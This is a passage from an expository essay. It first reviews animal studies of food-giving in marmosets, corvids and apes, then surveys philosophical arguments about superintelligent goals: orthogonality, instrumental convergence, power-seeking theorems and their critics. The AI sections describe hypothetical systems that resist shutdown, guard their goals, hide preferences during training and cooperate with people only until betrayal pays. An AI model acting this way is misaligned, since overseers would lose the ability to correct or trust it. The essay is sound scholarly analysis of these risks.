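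Pair bonds do not seem to explain why these monkeys gave each other food. Marmoset mates fed each other less often than chance would predict. Lion tamarins, close relatives of marmosets, were an exception, but after the researchers removed the breeding female from the group, the remaining tamarins still delivered food in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 98.6 per cent before.

These ratios make the evidence look stronger than it is. Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* that, apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders in the sample belonged to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. The statistical analysis accounted for common ancestry, but shared care and generosity may have evolved together only twice among these species, and the marmoset family could have become generous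 for another reason.

### Small-brained and generous

Marmosets are useful for separating motives from intelligence because they give readily and have small brains, even for their body size. *To Merge or not* (Miss, Santharuban and colleagues, 2026) compared children with three monkey species on a task in which two partners each controlled one of two handles. A sound indicated which handle to pull, and a correct choice earned both partners a reward. Of the monkeys, marmosets succeeded most often, although capuchins and macaques have larger brains. Only the marmosets among the monkeys tended to look at each other between the sound and the response. The task measured coordination rather than generosity, because both partners were rewarded, but it does show that animals with small brains can cooperate closely.

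Differences among marmosets also seem to follow their roles in raising young. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, found in data from 49 marmosets that groups with more female helpers gave less. Male helpers gave more if they were older or more experienced, but female helpers did not. Male helpers play a larger part in infant care, so this pattern would be expected if the motive to give is tied to that care. But the evidence is correlational, and male and female helpers differ in other ways too.

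### Magpies, crows and ravens

Birds are a more independent test because they are only distantly related to primates. In the 2016 study, Horn and colleagues adapted the experiment for two groups of azure-winged magpies, nine birds in all. These East Asian corvids breed cooperatively. When a bird landed on a perch, it tipped a seesaw that kept food within reach of the others for as long as the bird stayed on the perch.

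In the last two test sessions, the two groups delivered food in 98 and 96 per cent of trials. Five of the nine birds landed on the perch reliably more often when there was food to deliver than when the board was empty. The other four hardly landed, perhaps because the fast birds left them no time. The magpies gradually stopped landing when a net blocked the food. Because those sessions came last, the birds might have stopped out of boredom, so the researchers repeated the original test. This time the two groups landed in 92 and 98 per cent of trials with food and in 12 and 20 per cent of trials without it.

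*Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues, 2020) then compared 72 birds from eight species. Some species nest in colonies, while in others each pair defends a territory.

| Species | Breeds cooperatively | Nests in colonies | Birds per group | Food delivered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Yes | 5 and 4 | 98 and 64 |
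| Carrion crow | Yes | No | 6 | 57 |
| Jackdaw | No | Yes | 14 | 33 |
| Rook | No | Yes | 12 | 2 |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | No | 3 and 2 | 70 and 0 |
| Raven | No | No | 9 | 21 |
| Large-billed crow | No | No | 9 | 16 |
| Siberian jay | No | No | 5 and 3 | 0 and 0 |

These percentages include only food from birds that landed reliably more often in the test than in either control. That is why the second magpie group has 64 per cent here and 96 per cent in the earlier paper. Only 12 birds met this standard, so some of the figures describe individuals more than species. The carrion crows' 57 per cent came from two birds and the ravens' 21 per cent from one. In the New Caledonian group that scored 70 per cent, one juvenile supplied nearly all the food. The rooks' low score may mean little, because only three of the twelve rooks got used to the apparatus.

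The researchers also analysed how often 51 birds landed on the perch, whether or not another bird came for the food. Males from colonial species landed more than males from territorial ones, and this remained true whichever species the researchers left out. Females from cooperatively breeding species landed more than other females, but this result held in only two of the eight analyses that left out one species. It was also unexpected, since in many wild corvids males do more of the helping. Horn and colleagues suggest that breeding females may give food to keep helpers in the group, and that males in crowded colonies may give to advertise their rank. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results, so the explanations would need to be tested on new birds.

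Ravens show most clearly that clever animals are not always generous. They rival great apes in self-control and some kinds of reasoning, but in one experiment they chose at random between feeding only themselves and feeding a partner too, even though they gave up nothing by doing so. In another, they mostly stopped pulling trays once they got nothing for themselves. Carrion crows are also clever but gave much more, so cleverness does not prevent generosity either. Horn and colleagues saw no reason to think the territorial species in their sample were less intelligent than the others.

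### When generous species do not give

A year later, two of the generous species failed a different test. Horn, Zewald and colleagues (2021), in *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, trained seven crows and four magpies to exchange tokens with a person for food. A bird then received ten tokens in a compartment where it could not reach the person. Its group waited next door, where they could reach the person, and the bird only had to push a token through the mesh to share it. The birds passed three tokens in the whole experiment, all in a control condition where no other bird could receive them. They seemed to be trying to get the tokens closer to the exchange table.

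The researchers suspect that the birds did not understand what the tokens were worth. This explanation needs separate evidence, because a hypothesis that counts every success as generosity and every failure as confusion can never be proved wrong. The researchers had some. The birds hid only a few of the tokens they could not use, and the others rarely begged for them, although magpies do beg from a companion that has food. Ravens in a similar experiment hid about half of their tokens, as if saving them for later, but gave few or none away. This might mean that ravens understood the tokens and did not care to share them, though ravens generally hide objects more than crows do.

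The results for chimpanzees are harder to reconcile. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, suspected that chimpanzees in earlier experiments had helped others by accident, because they liked handling the equipment. They gave 13 chimpanzees a peg to release. For six, releasing the peg unlocked a box so that a partner could shake food out, and for the other seven it locked the box. If chimpanzees want to help, the first six should have released the peg more often. At first the two groups released it at almost the same rates, 83 and 86 per cent, and both soon lost interest.

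The chimpanzees might not have known what the peg did, so the researchers let them use the box themselves. When the food was for them, those whose peg unlocked the box released the peg 96 per cent of the time, and those whose peg locked the box never did. When only a partner could benefit, the groups again did not differ. The experiment is persuasive because the same action helped in one group and harmed in the other, so an interest in the peg could not be mistaken for kindness. Marmosets and magpies would be good subjects for the same design.

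However, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, found that chimpanzees provided resources to their groups even though this left them somewhat worse off. They did so more often, and for longer, when the others could actually benefit. The amount varied between neighbouring groups, with more tolerant groups giving more. The groups belong to the same species and share the same system of raising young, so that system cannot explain the differences between them. A single score for chimpanzees, like the one in the comparison of 15 species, leaves out these differences.

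Tolerance is central to a rival explanation, the self-domestication hypothesis, which holds that helpfulness evolved as a by-product of selection against aggression. It predicts that bonobos will be generous, because they are reputed to be more peaceful than chimpanzees. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task*, gave the group service test to a zoo group of 13. The adults delivered nothing, and three young bonobos made eight deliveries between them in 350 trials. This fits the cooperative breeding hypothesis better, but one zoo group is weak evidence about the whole species, since chimpanzees, the bonobo's closest relatives, vary so much from group to group.

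Human children also look generous or indifferent depending on the test. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a choice task in which five-year-olds showed no preference for feeding a partner. Seven-year-olds preferred to feed the partner only when their own reward was the better one, and chimpanzees behaved much like the seven-year-olds. Yet children of kindergarten age gave generously in the group service test. Failing one such test is therefore weak evidence that a species has no wish to help. Success in a well-controlled test is more informative because it is harder to explain in other ways.

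### Is shared care the cause?

Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, doubt that the primate experiments measure anything that cooperative breeding could have selected for. The experiments mostly test unprompted giving between adults. Wild marmosets and tamarins give food almost exclusively to the young, often by tolerating theft, and they frequently resist. Thornton and colleagues also object that the measure of shared care includes fathers. Paternal care is common in species that do not breed cooperatively, and the hormones and infant signals that prompt it might be enough to explain what helpers do.

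The objection about wild behaviour weakens the claim that selection favoured generosity between adults. But selection could have favoured a readiness to feed the young that also appears between adults when food is plentiful and a handle makes giving easy. The motive would then have converged in a narrower form than the tests suggest. The objection about fathers is harder to answer with the primate data, because the care score combines help from fathers with help from others. The corvid data are more useful because both parents feed the young in all eight species, so the comparison concerns help from birds other than the parents, but only two of the eight species breed cooperatively.

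However, Verspeek and colleagues note that researchers have found no giving in some experiments with cooperatively breeding meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, and have found it in long-tailed macaques, which do not breed cooperatively. Shared care may make generosity more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an animal to pass one of these tests.

### Giving and wanting to give

Even a clear pass doesn't show why the animal gave. *Prosocial* usually describes behaviour intended to benefit others, but *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* notes that many researchers require only that the act be voluntary and intentional, whatever its ultimate goal. An animal could therefore count as prosocial if it intends another to eat but cares only about what it gets in return.

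*Marmoset prosociality is intentional* (Burkart and van Schaik, 2020) tested whether marmosets at least have the nearer goal. A group pulled the handle in 16 per cent of trials when nobody was on the other side to receive the food. When half the group was there, the remaining half pulled in 56 per cent. In another group, the giver let go of the handle in the same second as the recipient took the food in 79 per cent of 231 deliveries. When some recipients left the food untouched in a third experiment, the marmosets that usually gave most were also the most likely to look at the recipient or go looking for it, as if they had expected it to eat.

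This is good evidence that the marmosets were trying to get food to another animal, but it does not establish that they wanted this for its own sake. A helper that fed others to gain status, or so that the breeding pair would let it stay, would also hold the handle until the food was gone. For that helper, giving would be an instrumental goal. One way to tell the difference is to remove the suspected reward and see whether the giving stops. Burkart and van Schaik report an experiment close to this, in which marmosets shared more food with infants when no other adult was there. An animal that shared only to impress its group should have shared less. It might still expect some later benefit from the infant, but reputation is no longer a likely explanation.

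An evolutionary benefit to the giver also doesn't prove that its motive is selfish. Children carry their parents' genes, so natural selection favours parents who feed them, but a parent may simply want the child to be fed. Similarly, if male jackdaws that give away food rise in rank, this could explain why the behaviour evolved even if jackdaws don't want rank. A jackdaw might want the other bird to eat, want higher rank, or just find giving pleasant, and it would land on a perch equally often in each case.

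### Different pressures on motives and on intelligence

Despite these doubts, motives can probably converge. Marmosets and azure-winged magpies both deliver food that they can't have themselves, and both largely stop when nobody can benefit. They are unlikely to have inherited this readiness from their last common ancestor, because it lived so long ago and so many of their relatives give little. The behaviour may still rely on older chemistry that both inherited. The hormone oxytocin is linked to food sharing in marmosets, and mesotocin, its counterpart in birds, influences giving in pinyon jays.

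The pressures behind this convergence differ from those that favour problem-solving. Better memory and self-control help an animal that must find hidden food or outwit a rival, whatever it does with the food. When a group raises its young together, an animal in it benefits from being willing to feed them, which takes no special intelligence. Thornton and colleagues report that even Burkart and van Schaik, who defend the hypothesis, accept that there is little evidence that cooperative breeding poses distinct cognitive challenges.

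In the latest version of the hypothesis, *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) argue that shared care came early and made larger human brains possible. Larger brains take longer to mature, so children depend on others for longer, and a mother raising them alone would have too few children. With help, she could have the next child sooner. They also consider other starting points, such as upright walking, but our ancestors walked upright millions of years before their brains began to grow after birth as ours do.

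In response to earlier versions of this account, Thornton and colleagues objected that help with the young frees resources but does not determine how evolution uses them. Marmosets and tamarins have the highest reproductive output of any primates, yet their brains stayed small even though their lineage separated from its nearest independently breeding relatives more than 20 million years ago. The 2025 account answers part of the objection by explaining how our ancestors could raise slow-growing children, but it still needs a separate explanation of why larger brains were an advantage. If this account is right, generosity helped make human intelligence possible, which is a different claim from saying that intelligence made us generous.

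Shared care also favours motives narrower than general kindness. In all these experiments the animals gave to members of their own group, so the results don't show how they would treat strangers. In many cooperatively breeding species a few animals do most of the breeding, and in some of these species they maintain that position through open conflict. Darwin's hive-bees are an extreme case of care combined with conflict, since the workers that feed the young also kill their brothers.

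## A superintelligent optimizer with an arbitrary goal

Natural selection shaped the motives of animals, and it probably would have shaped those of an intelligent alien too. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) writes that it would not be surprising if such an alien cared about food, injury, its offspring or, in a social species, its reputation. He points out that an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever or make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a goal like that than one with human values.

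Nobody has built a superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task, so the dispute about its goals rests mostly on argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

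### One name for three claims

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. One is that agents with almost any pairing of intelligence and goal are possible. Another is that if people can build a superintelligence at all, they can build one with almost any goal. A third is that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the minds that come to exist. The third claim can be false even if the first two are true. Similarly, any engine can go into a car of any colour, and a factory could build every combination, but powerful cars might still be red more often than weak ones.

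Bostrom argues only that such an optimizer is possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. His colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis and admits that the original is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as becoming much less efficient, and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes it twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. For agents that people could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains the goal very little.

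*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes a strong form of the possibility claim, that the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a given goal poses no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve that goal. In its example, an alien credibly offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. This shows that ordinary intelligence can serve a strange goal, though for us paperclips would be only an instrumental goal, a means of getting the money.

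None of this supports the claim that goals and intelligence will be uncorrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility, then reason as if they had shown that goals and intelligence are almost unrelated, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair, but a warning about AI doesn't need the stronger claim. Armstrong expects particular teams using particular methods to aim at a small range of goals. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

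### A planner with a replaceable goal

The core argument for possibility uses an agent with two separate parts. One is a model of the world, which gives the probability P(outcome | action) of each outcome if the agent takes a certain action. The other is a utility function, U(outcome), which scores each outcome by how well it meets the agent's goal. The planner searches through the available actions and chooses the one with the highest value of

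Σ P(outcome | action) · U(outcome)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Imagine that it controls an empty plot of land. A factory there would make 10,000 paperclips and a forest would have 500 trees. If neither appears, the land stays bare.

| Action | Chance of a factory | Chance of a forest | Expected paperclips | Expected trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.8 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Plant | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 350 |
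| Do nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 50 |

The planner makes paperclips if U counts paperclips and plants trees if U counts trees. A programmer can turn one planner into the other by replacing U, without changing the probabilities or the search procedure. If the two planners ran on identical chips, they would match in capability, algorithm, representation and implementation, and differ only in motivation.

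Knowledge about morality goes into the world model along with the optimizer's other knowledge. The paperclip-maker might accurately predict that local people would grieve over the loss of a forest. That prediction affects its choice only if U counts grief, or if grieving people might sabotage the factory.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes this separation between knowledge and values. That is true, but a claim about possibility needs only one working design, and this one has the separation built in. The objection is stronger against inferences from the planner to other kinds of mind. A trained neural network has no labelled component for U, and changing its goals might also change what it knows or how well it plans.

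Even in the planner, U depends on the world model in one respect, because U has to score outcomes in the model's terms. If the planner replaced its ordinary concepts with a description of atoms, it would need to define "paperclip" in terms of atoms. Bostrom notes that an agent may have to translate its goal this way when its world model changes.

### From possible agents to ones that people could build

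A planner that considered every action and outcome would need far too much computing power. Armstrong starts from an even less practical agent, AIXI, a mathematical ideal that maximises whatever reward signal it receives but could not run on any computer. He then imagines an agent with AIXI's resources designing an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue its designer's goal. If the design would work, a practical agent with that goal is possible, even though its designer could not exist.

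Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this must accept that no program could pursue certain goals efficiently. Then even a human society with vast resources, a strong motive and a million years could not build such a program. Nor could the society pursue the goal efficiently itself, since Armstrong counts a society as a kind of algorithm. He finds this last consequence especially hard to reconcile with human nature.

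His first argument about what we could build is that if people can build human-level AI, they can probably give it any goal that some person has had, and people have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. To extend the argument beyond human goals, he imagines someone held at gunpoint, who will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands without becoming less intelligent. A program could combine both roles, with a simple part that measures progress towards making more paperclips and punishes the rest of the program for falling behind. The clever part's only goal would be to survive, but the system as a whole would pursue paperclips.

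This arrangement fails if the clever part can disable the simple one, as a superintelligence might well do. Armstrong's argument for the superintelligent case instead uses an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI that wants paperclips could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and pick the one with the most paperclips. In the planner's terms, the oracle supplies P and the AI supplies U, and together they form a superintelligent paperclip-maker. Someone who thinks this combination is impossible therefore has to explain why nobody could build an accurate oracle. An opponent could answer that a superintelligent oracle would have goals of its own and would refuse to help, but they would have to argue for that too.

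Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. Every superintelligence people design might end up with one of a few goals, or there might only be some large categories of goals that none of them could have. He thinks the first is very unlikely, because it would have to happen even to designers who knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. He quotes someone who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his arguments against the second are weaker.

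### What selection for capability leaves open

Today's developers train large networks rather than writing a utility function into them. So whether a planner's goal can be replaced is a separate question from whether training a network for capability also determines its goal.

Suppose developers test many planners and keep those with the highest scores. A planner that has inaccurate probabilities or overlooks good actions will make mistakes whatever it wants, so this selection favours an accurate P and a good search. It affects U much less, because planners with different goals can all have reason to score well. On a forestry test, one planner might want trees, another might want high scores, and a third might want paperclips and expect that passing will put it in charge of some land. All three will try their best, so the test filters out only goals that give a planner no reason to do well.

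Different goals can also lead to the same actions without any such scheming. If wire in a workshop can only be bent into paperclips, a planner that wants paperclips and one that wants to use up wire will behave identically. If the workshop also has a furnace, the second planner will melt the wire. Had the furnace been there during training, the developers would have seen the difference and discarded that planner. A training task thus constrains U if it includes situations where rival goals lead to different actions, and if the agent has no reason to hide its preference until training ends.

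The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn as much reward as it can. Developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to excel at earning it. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever, with superhuman skill and no sensible purpose. Dung treats the reward as the system's goal, but by "goal" he means a pattern of behaviour. The circling alone wouldn't show whether a system wanted the points or had merely learned a habit that earned them.

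He also leaves open whether only some rewards can produce the range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. A system can't learn chemistry or diplomacy from a reward for points in one game, for example. If only some rewards can produce that range, the need for broad ability would limit the choice of reward, and therefore the likely goals. Dung argues that critics of orthogonality should try to show that some abilities are impossible to have or to learn without particular final goals.

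*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether training would go wrong badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Systems sometimes carry a mistaken goal into new situations, but many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and none comes close to the failure the most worrying arguments require. In one standard example, a system collects keys and ignores the chests they open, and any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. The lack of severe examples is relevant evidence about the systems people build. The ability to explain the mistake is weaker evidence, because it belongs to P, and a planner that wanted keys could give the same explanation. Experiments are needed to establish whether trained models behave in line with what they can explain.

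### Different goals, the same first step

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent has time for two steps, and a direct attempt at its goal succeeds with probability 0.2. If it makes two independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

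Alternatively, it can use the first step to raise funds, which works with probability 0.9. Its one remaining attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8 if it has the funds and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the total is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The figures are the same whether the agent wants a paperclip factory or a forest. Both agents raise funds first, so an observer could not tell them apart until one bought wire and the other bought saplings. An agent whose final goal is to hold no funds gets no benefit from raising them, so it won't.

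Such a goal is unusual, but fundraising can also be a poor choice for ordinary goals. If each direct attempt succeeded with probability 0.6, two attempts would give a 0.84 chance of success, compared with 0.78 for raising funds first. With the original figures, fundraising is worthwhile only if it works more than about 27 per cent of the time. The argument therefore depends on how hard the task is and what the agent gives up to prepare, as well as on the goal.

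The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises it as the claim that any efficient goal-directed system would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody would have to program these tendencies in. Avoiding shutdown, for example, helps with almost any objective, because a disabled system makes no further progress. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, but Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He remarks that most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

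Bostrom's list of instrumental goals is survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, and he attaches conditions to each. Software that can copy itself may care little whether any one copy survives. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to learn more itself. An agent might also change its final goals on purpose, for instance to convince others that it will keep its promises.

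Bostrom is less willing to make exceptions for resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check the count, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. With advanced enough technology, one self-copying spacecraft could start to colonise a large part of the universe, so even an agent that cared only about a single planet might find distant matter worth collecting for defences. The conclusion is weaker for an agent with powerful rivals, since they may already have taken the resources, and he admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would change the argument.

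A machine that cooperates with people may share only an instrumental goal with them, not a final one, so its cooperation in one situation is poor evidence of goodwill in another. For example, a machine whose final goal is to calculate pi may cooperate with people for years because they maintain its hardware. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying them.

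### Counting the goals that favour power

One example can't show how common the effect is. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states and actions that lead from one state to another. Each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

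A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can switch itself off permanently, or stay on and move to either of two states, A and B, where it can remain. It maximizes its average reward over the long run, so it should go to whichever of the three end states has the highest reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Switching off is optimal in the two assignments that give the off state the highest reward, and staying on is optimal in the other four. With 99 alternatives to the off state, staying on would be optimal in 99% of assignments.

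The proof turns this counting into a general argument about symmetry. If the states that one action makes available include a copy of those that another makes available, then for each reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping rewards between matching states gives one that favours the larger. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to earn reward from then on:

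POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of ½, because the agent must accept whatever reward is there. A state has a power of ⅔ if the agent can either stay there or move permanently to one other state, because ⅔ is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

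The theorem's proof doesn't depend on human psychology, so it answers the charge that people who fear power-seeking machines are just projecting human ambition onto them. But the theorem concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn for later work. "Most reward functions" also doesn't mean "most systems that people will train", because developers don't pick rewards at random. An agent rewarded only in the off state will switch itself off, however many other reward functions favour staying on.

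The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow begins *Instrumental Divergence* with a gap in the usual argument. Something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. Likewise, an agent that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by first improving its own mind or gathering resources.

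To see what remains of the thesis, he imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether it is more likely to choose some actions than others. He finds that it is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its present desires intact or give it more options later. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources, better thinking or better technology. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

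Having more options is not the same as having more power, because more options can take more effort to choose from and can make others resentful. In a later comment, Gallow adds that two of the biases he describes work in opposite directions. An action that opens up more choices is part of more possible plans, which makes it more likely that one of them is best, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance. He says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case.

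Gallow and Turner's group reach different conclusions partly because they count goals differently. Turner's group assigns rewards to states, so an agent doesn't care how it reached one. Gallow assigns desires to whole ways the world could be, including how each result came about. A random desire might therefore rank a world where a forest grew after a fundraising campaign far below one where the same forest grew without it. The paperclip-maker and the forest-planter care only about the result, which is why funds help them both. Their example is a better guide to the goals that training produces than a random draw from all conceivable desires if those goals are mostly about results, but a worse one if they are largely about how to act, such as following instructions or asking permission.

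Two other objections concern the step from having a goal to pursuing a means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and finds that existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The planner described above would preserve its goal, because it scores every future by its present U, and a future in which it has stopped wanting paperclips will usually contain fewer paperclips. But that follows from its design, and another agent could be good at finding means to its current ends without giving any weight to whether it will keep them.

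*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a conclusion that holds despite most of the points above. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, and intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, then before releasing a very capable system we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This is a reason to test the system, but it doesn't establish how likely the danger is.

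### Would a superintelligence see that its goal was wrong?

The oldest objection to orthogonality is that an intelligent enough mind would discover what is right and act on it. Dung sets out Olle Häggström's version, which assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that they can be known, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). If so, a superintelligence would presumably know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them.

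Many specialists accept these premises. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On internalism, 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards it and 45 per cent favoured the opposite view. But Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so probably fewer people accept the whole argument than these figures suggest.

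Bostrom replies that orthogonality can hold even if beliefs sometimes motivate action. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral one. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it worked like a human belief or desire. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, using Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

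Dung grants a strong form of internalism and argues that it still wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. Some people seem to understand ethics well but feel no motivation to follow it, and psychopaths may be real examples. A strong internalist has to say that such people don't make genuine moral judgements and use words like "ought" without fully meaning them. The internalist can say the same about a superintelligence that writes excellent papers on ethics and then turns everyone into paperclips, but describing the machine this way wouldn't make anyone safer.

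A system with superhuman skill in science, strategy and persuasion would be dangerous even if it were incapable of genuine moral judgement. A critic could argue that such a system isn't superintelligent, because it lacks an ability and so doesn't outperform people at everything. But that definition would exclude some machines we have reason to fear.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept orthogonality for instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal. But the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival also predicts that a superintelligence would escape our control, and they argue that this prediction depends on general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

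Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to the Go-playing program AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it has to think about more than the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that can have these thoughts couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People question their goals and sometimes change them, and a mind with all our abilities and more should be able to do so too.

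Dung accepts that it probably could, but replies that it might have no motive to change its goal, since the change would usually be a loss by the standard of its present goal. In the planner's terms, thinking beyond the board adds outcomes and actions to P, such as power cuts and bribes, and leaves U unchanged. The ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments is only one sense of intelligence, but it seems broad enough to make a system dangerous without making it give up its goal.

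The comparison with people is harder to dismiss. Bostrom himself mentions people who decide to have a child expecting to come to love it for its own sake, although they don't particularly like children yet. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives for things like food and oxygen, which we don't revise. That seems too narrow an account of what people value for its own sake. Dung's better suggestion is that a machine may get its goals from a process separate from its reasoning, even if people don't. Whether it does depends on how developers build it. A digital copy of a human brain might reconsider its aims as we do, while a planner with a fixed U would not.

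Dung also discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may develop together through learning. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a superintelligent paperclip-maker is still possible but might be less likely. Dung answers that moral skill isn't moral motivation. That answer is enough to defend the possibility of such a system, but it doesn't settle how often moral skill and moral motivation would arise together in systems that learn.

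### Bodies that suit some goals better than others

Several critics object to treating intelligence as separate from a body and its needs. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) argues from research on embodied cognition that emotions, desires and a sense of self are closely connected parts of human intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Both are reasonable accounts of animals, whose intelligence and motives had to work together from the start, but they are evidence about a machine only to the extent that its intelligence develops in a similar way.

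Michael Timothy Bennett's version is meant to cover every agent. Bennett (2023) calls treating software as separate from the hardware that interprets it "computational dualism", by analogy with mind-body dualism. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (Bennett, 2025) applies this criticism to AIXI, the ideal agent that Armstrong relied on. AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that runs its programs, and a bad choice can make it perform arbitrarily poorly. Bennett treats this machine as a kind of body. He adds that every body favours some goals over others, and concludes that intelligence, body and goals are not independent.

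This is a problem for the simple picture in which U can be replaced while everything else stays the same. If we change the goal of a planner with a digging arm from planting trees to playing the violin, its world model and search stay intact, but it will do much worse. Armstrong says AIXI outperforms any other agent "up to a finite constant", but by Bennett's argument that constant may be very large.

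But a bias toward some goals doesn't rule out others. To refute the possibility claim, Bennett would need to show that there is a goal no capable agent could have in any body, but he says that any policy can be optimal in the right body. A designer who changes the goal can therefore change the body too. His argument is stronger against the idea that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in practice, since people will build machines with particular bodies for particular jobs. The link may be weak for a superintelligence that can build new tools, because it could adapt its body to its goal.

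### Goals under competition

An April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a superintelligent paperclip-maker is possible. But it argues that such an agent is not a likely result of realistic training, self-improvement and competition, because agents that value intelligence itself would tend to outcompete agents with narrow goals. It adds that the winners might still be completely indifferent to humans.

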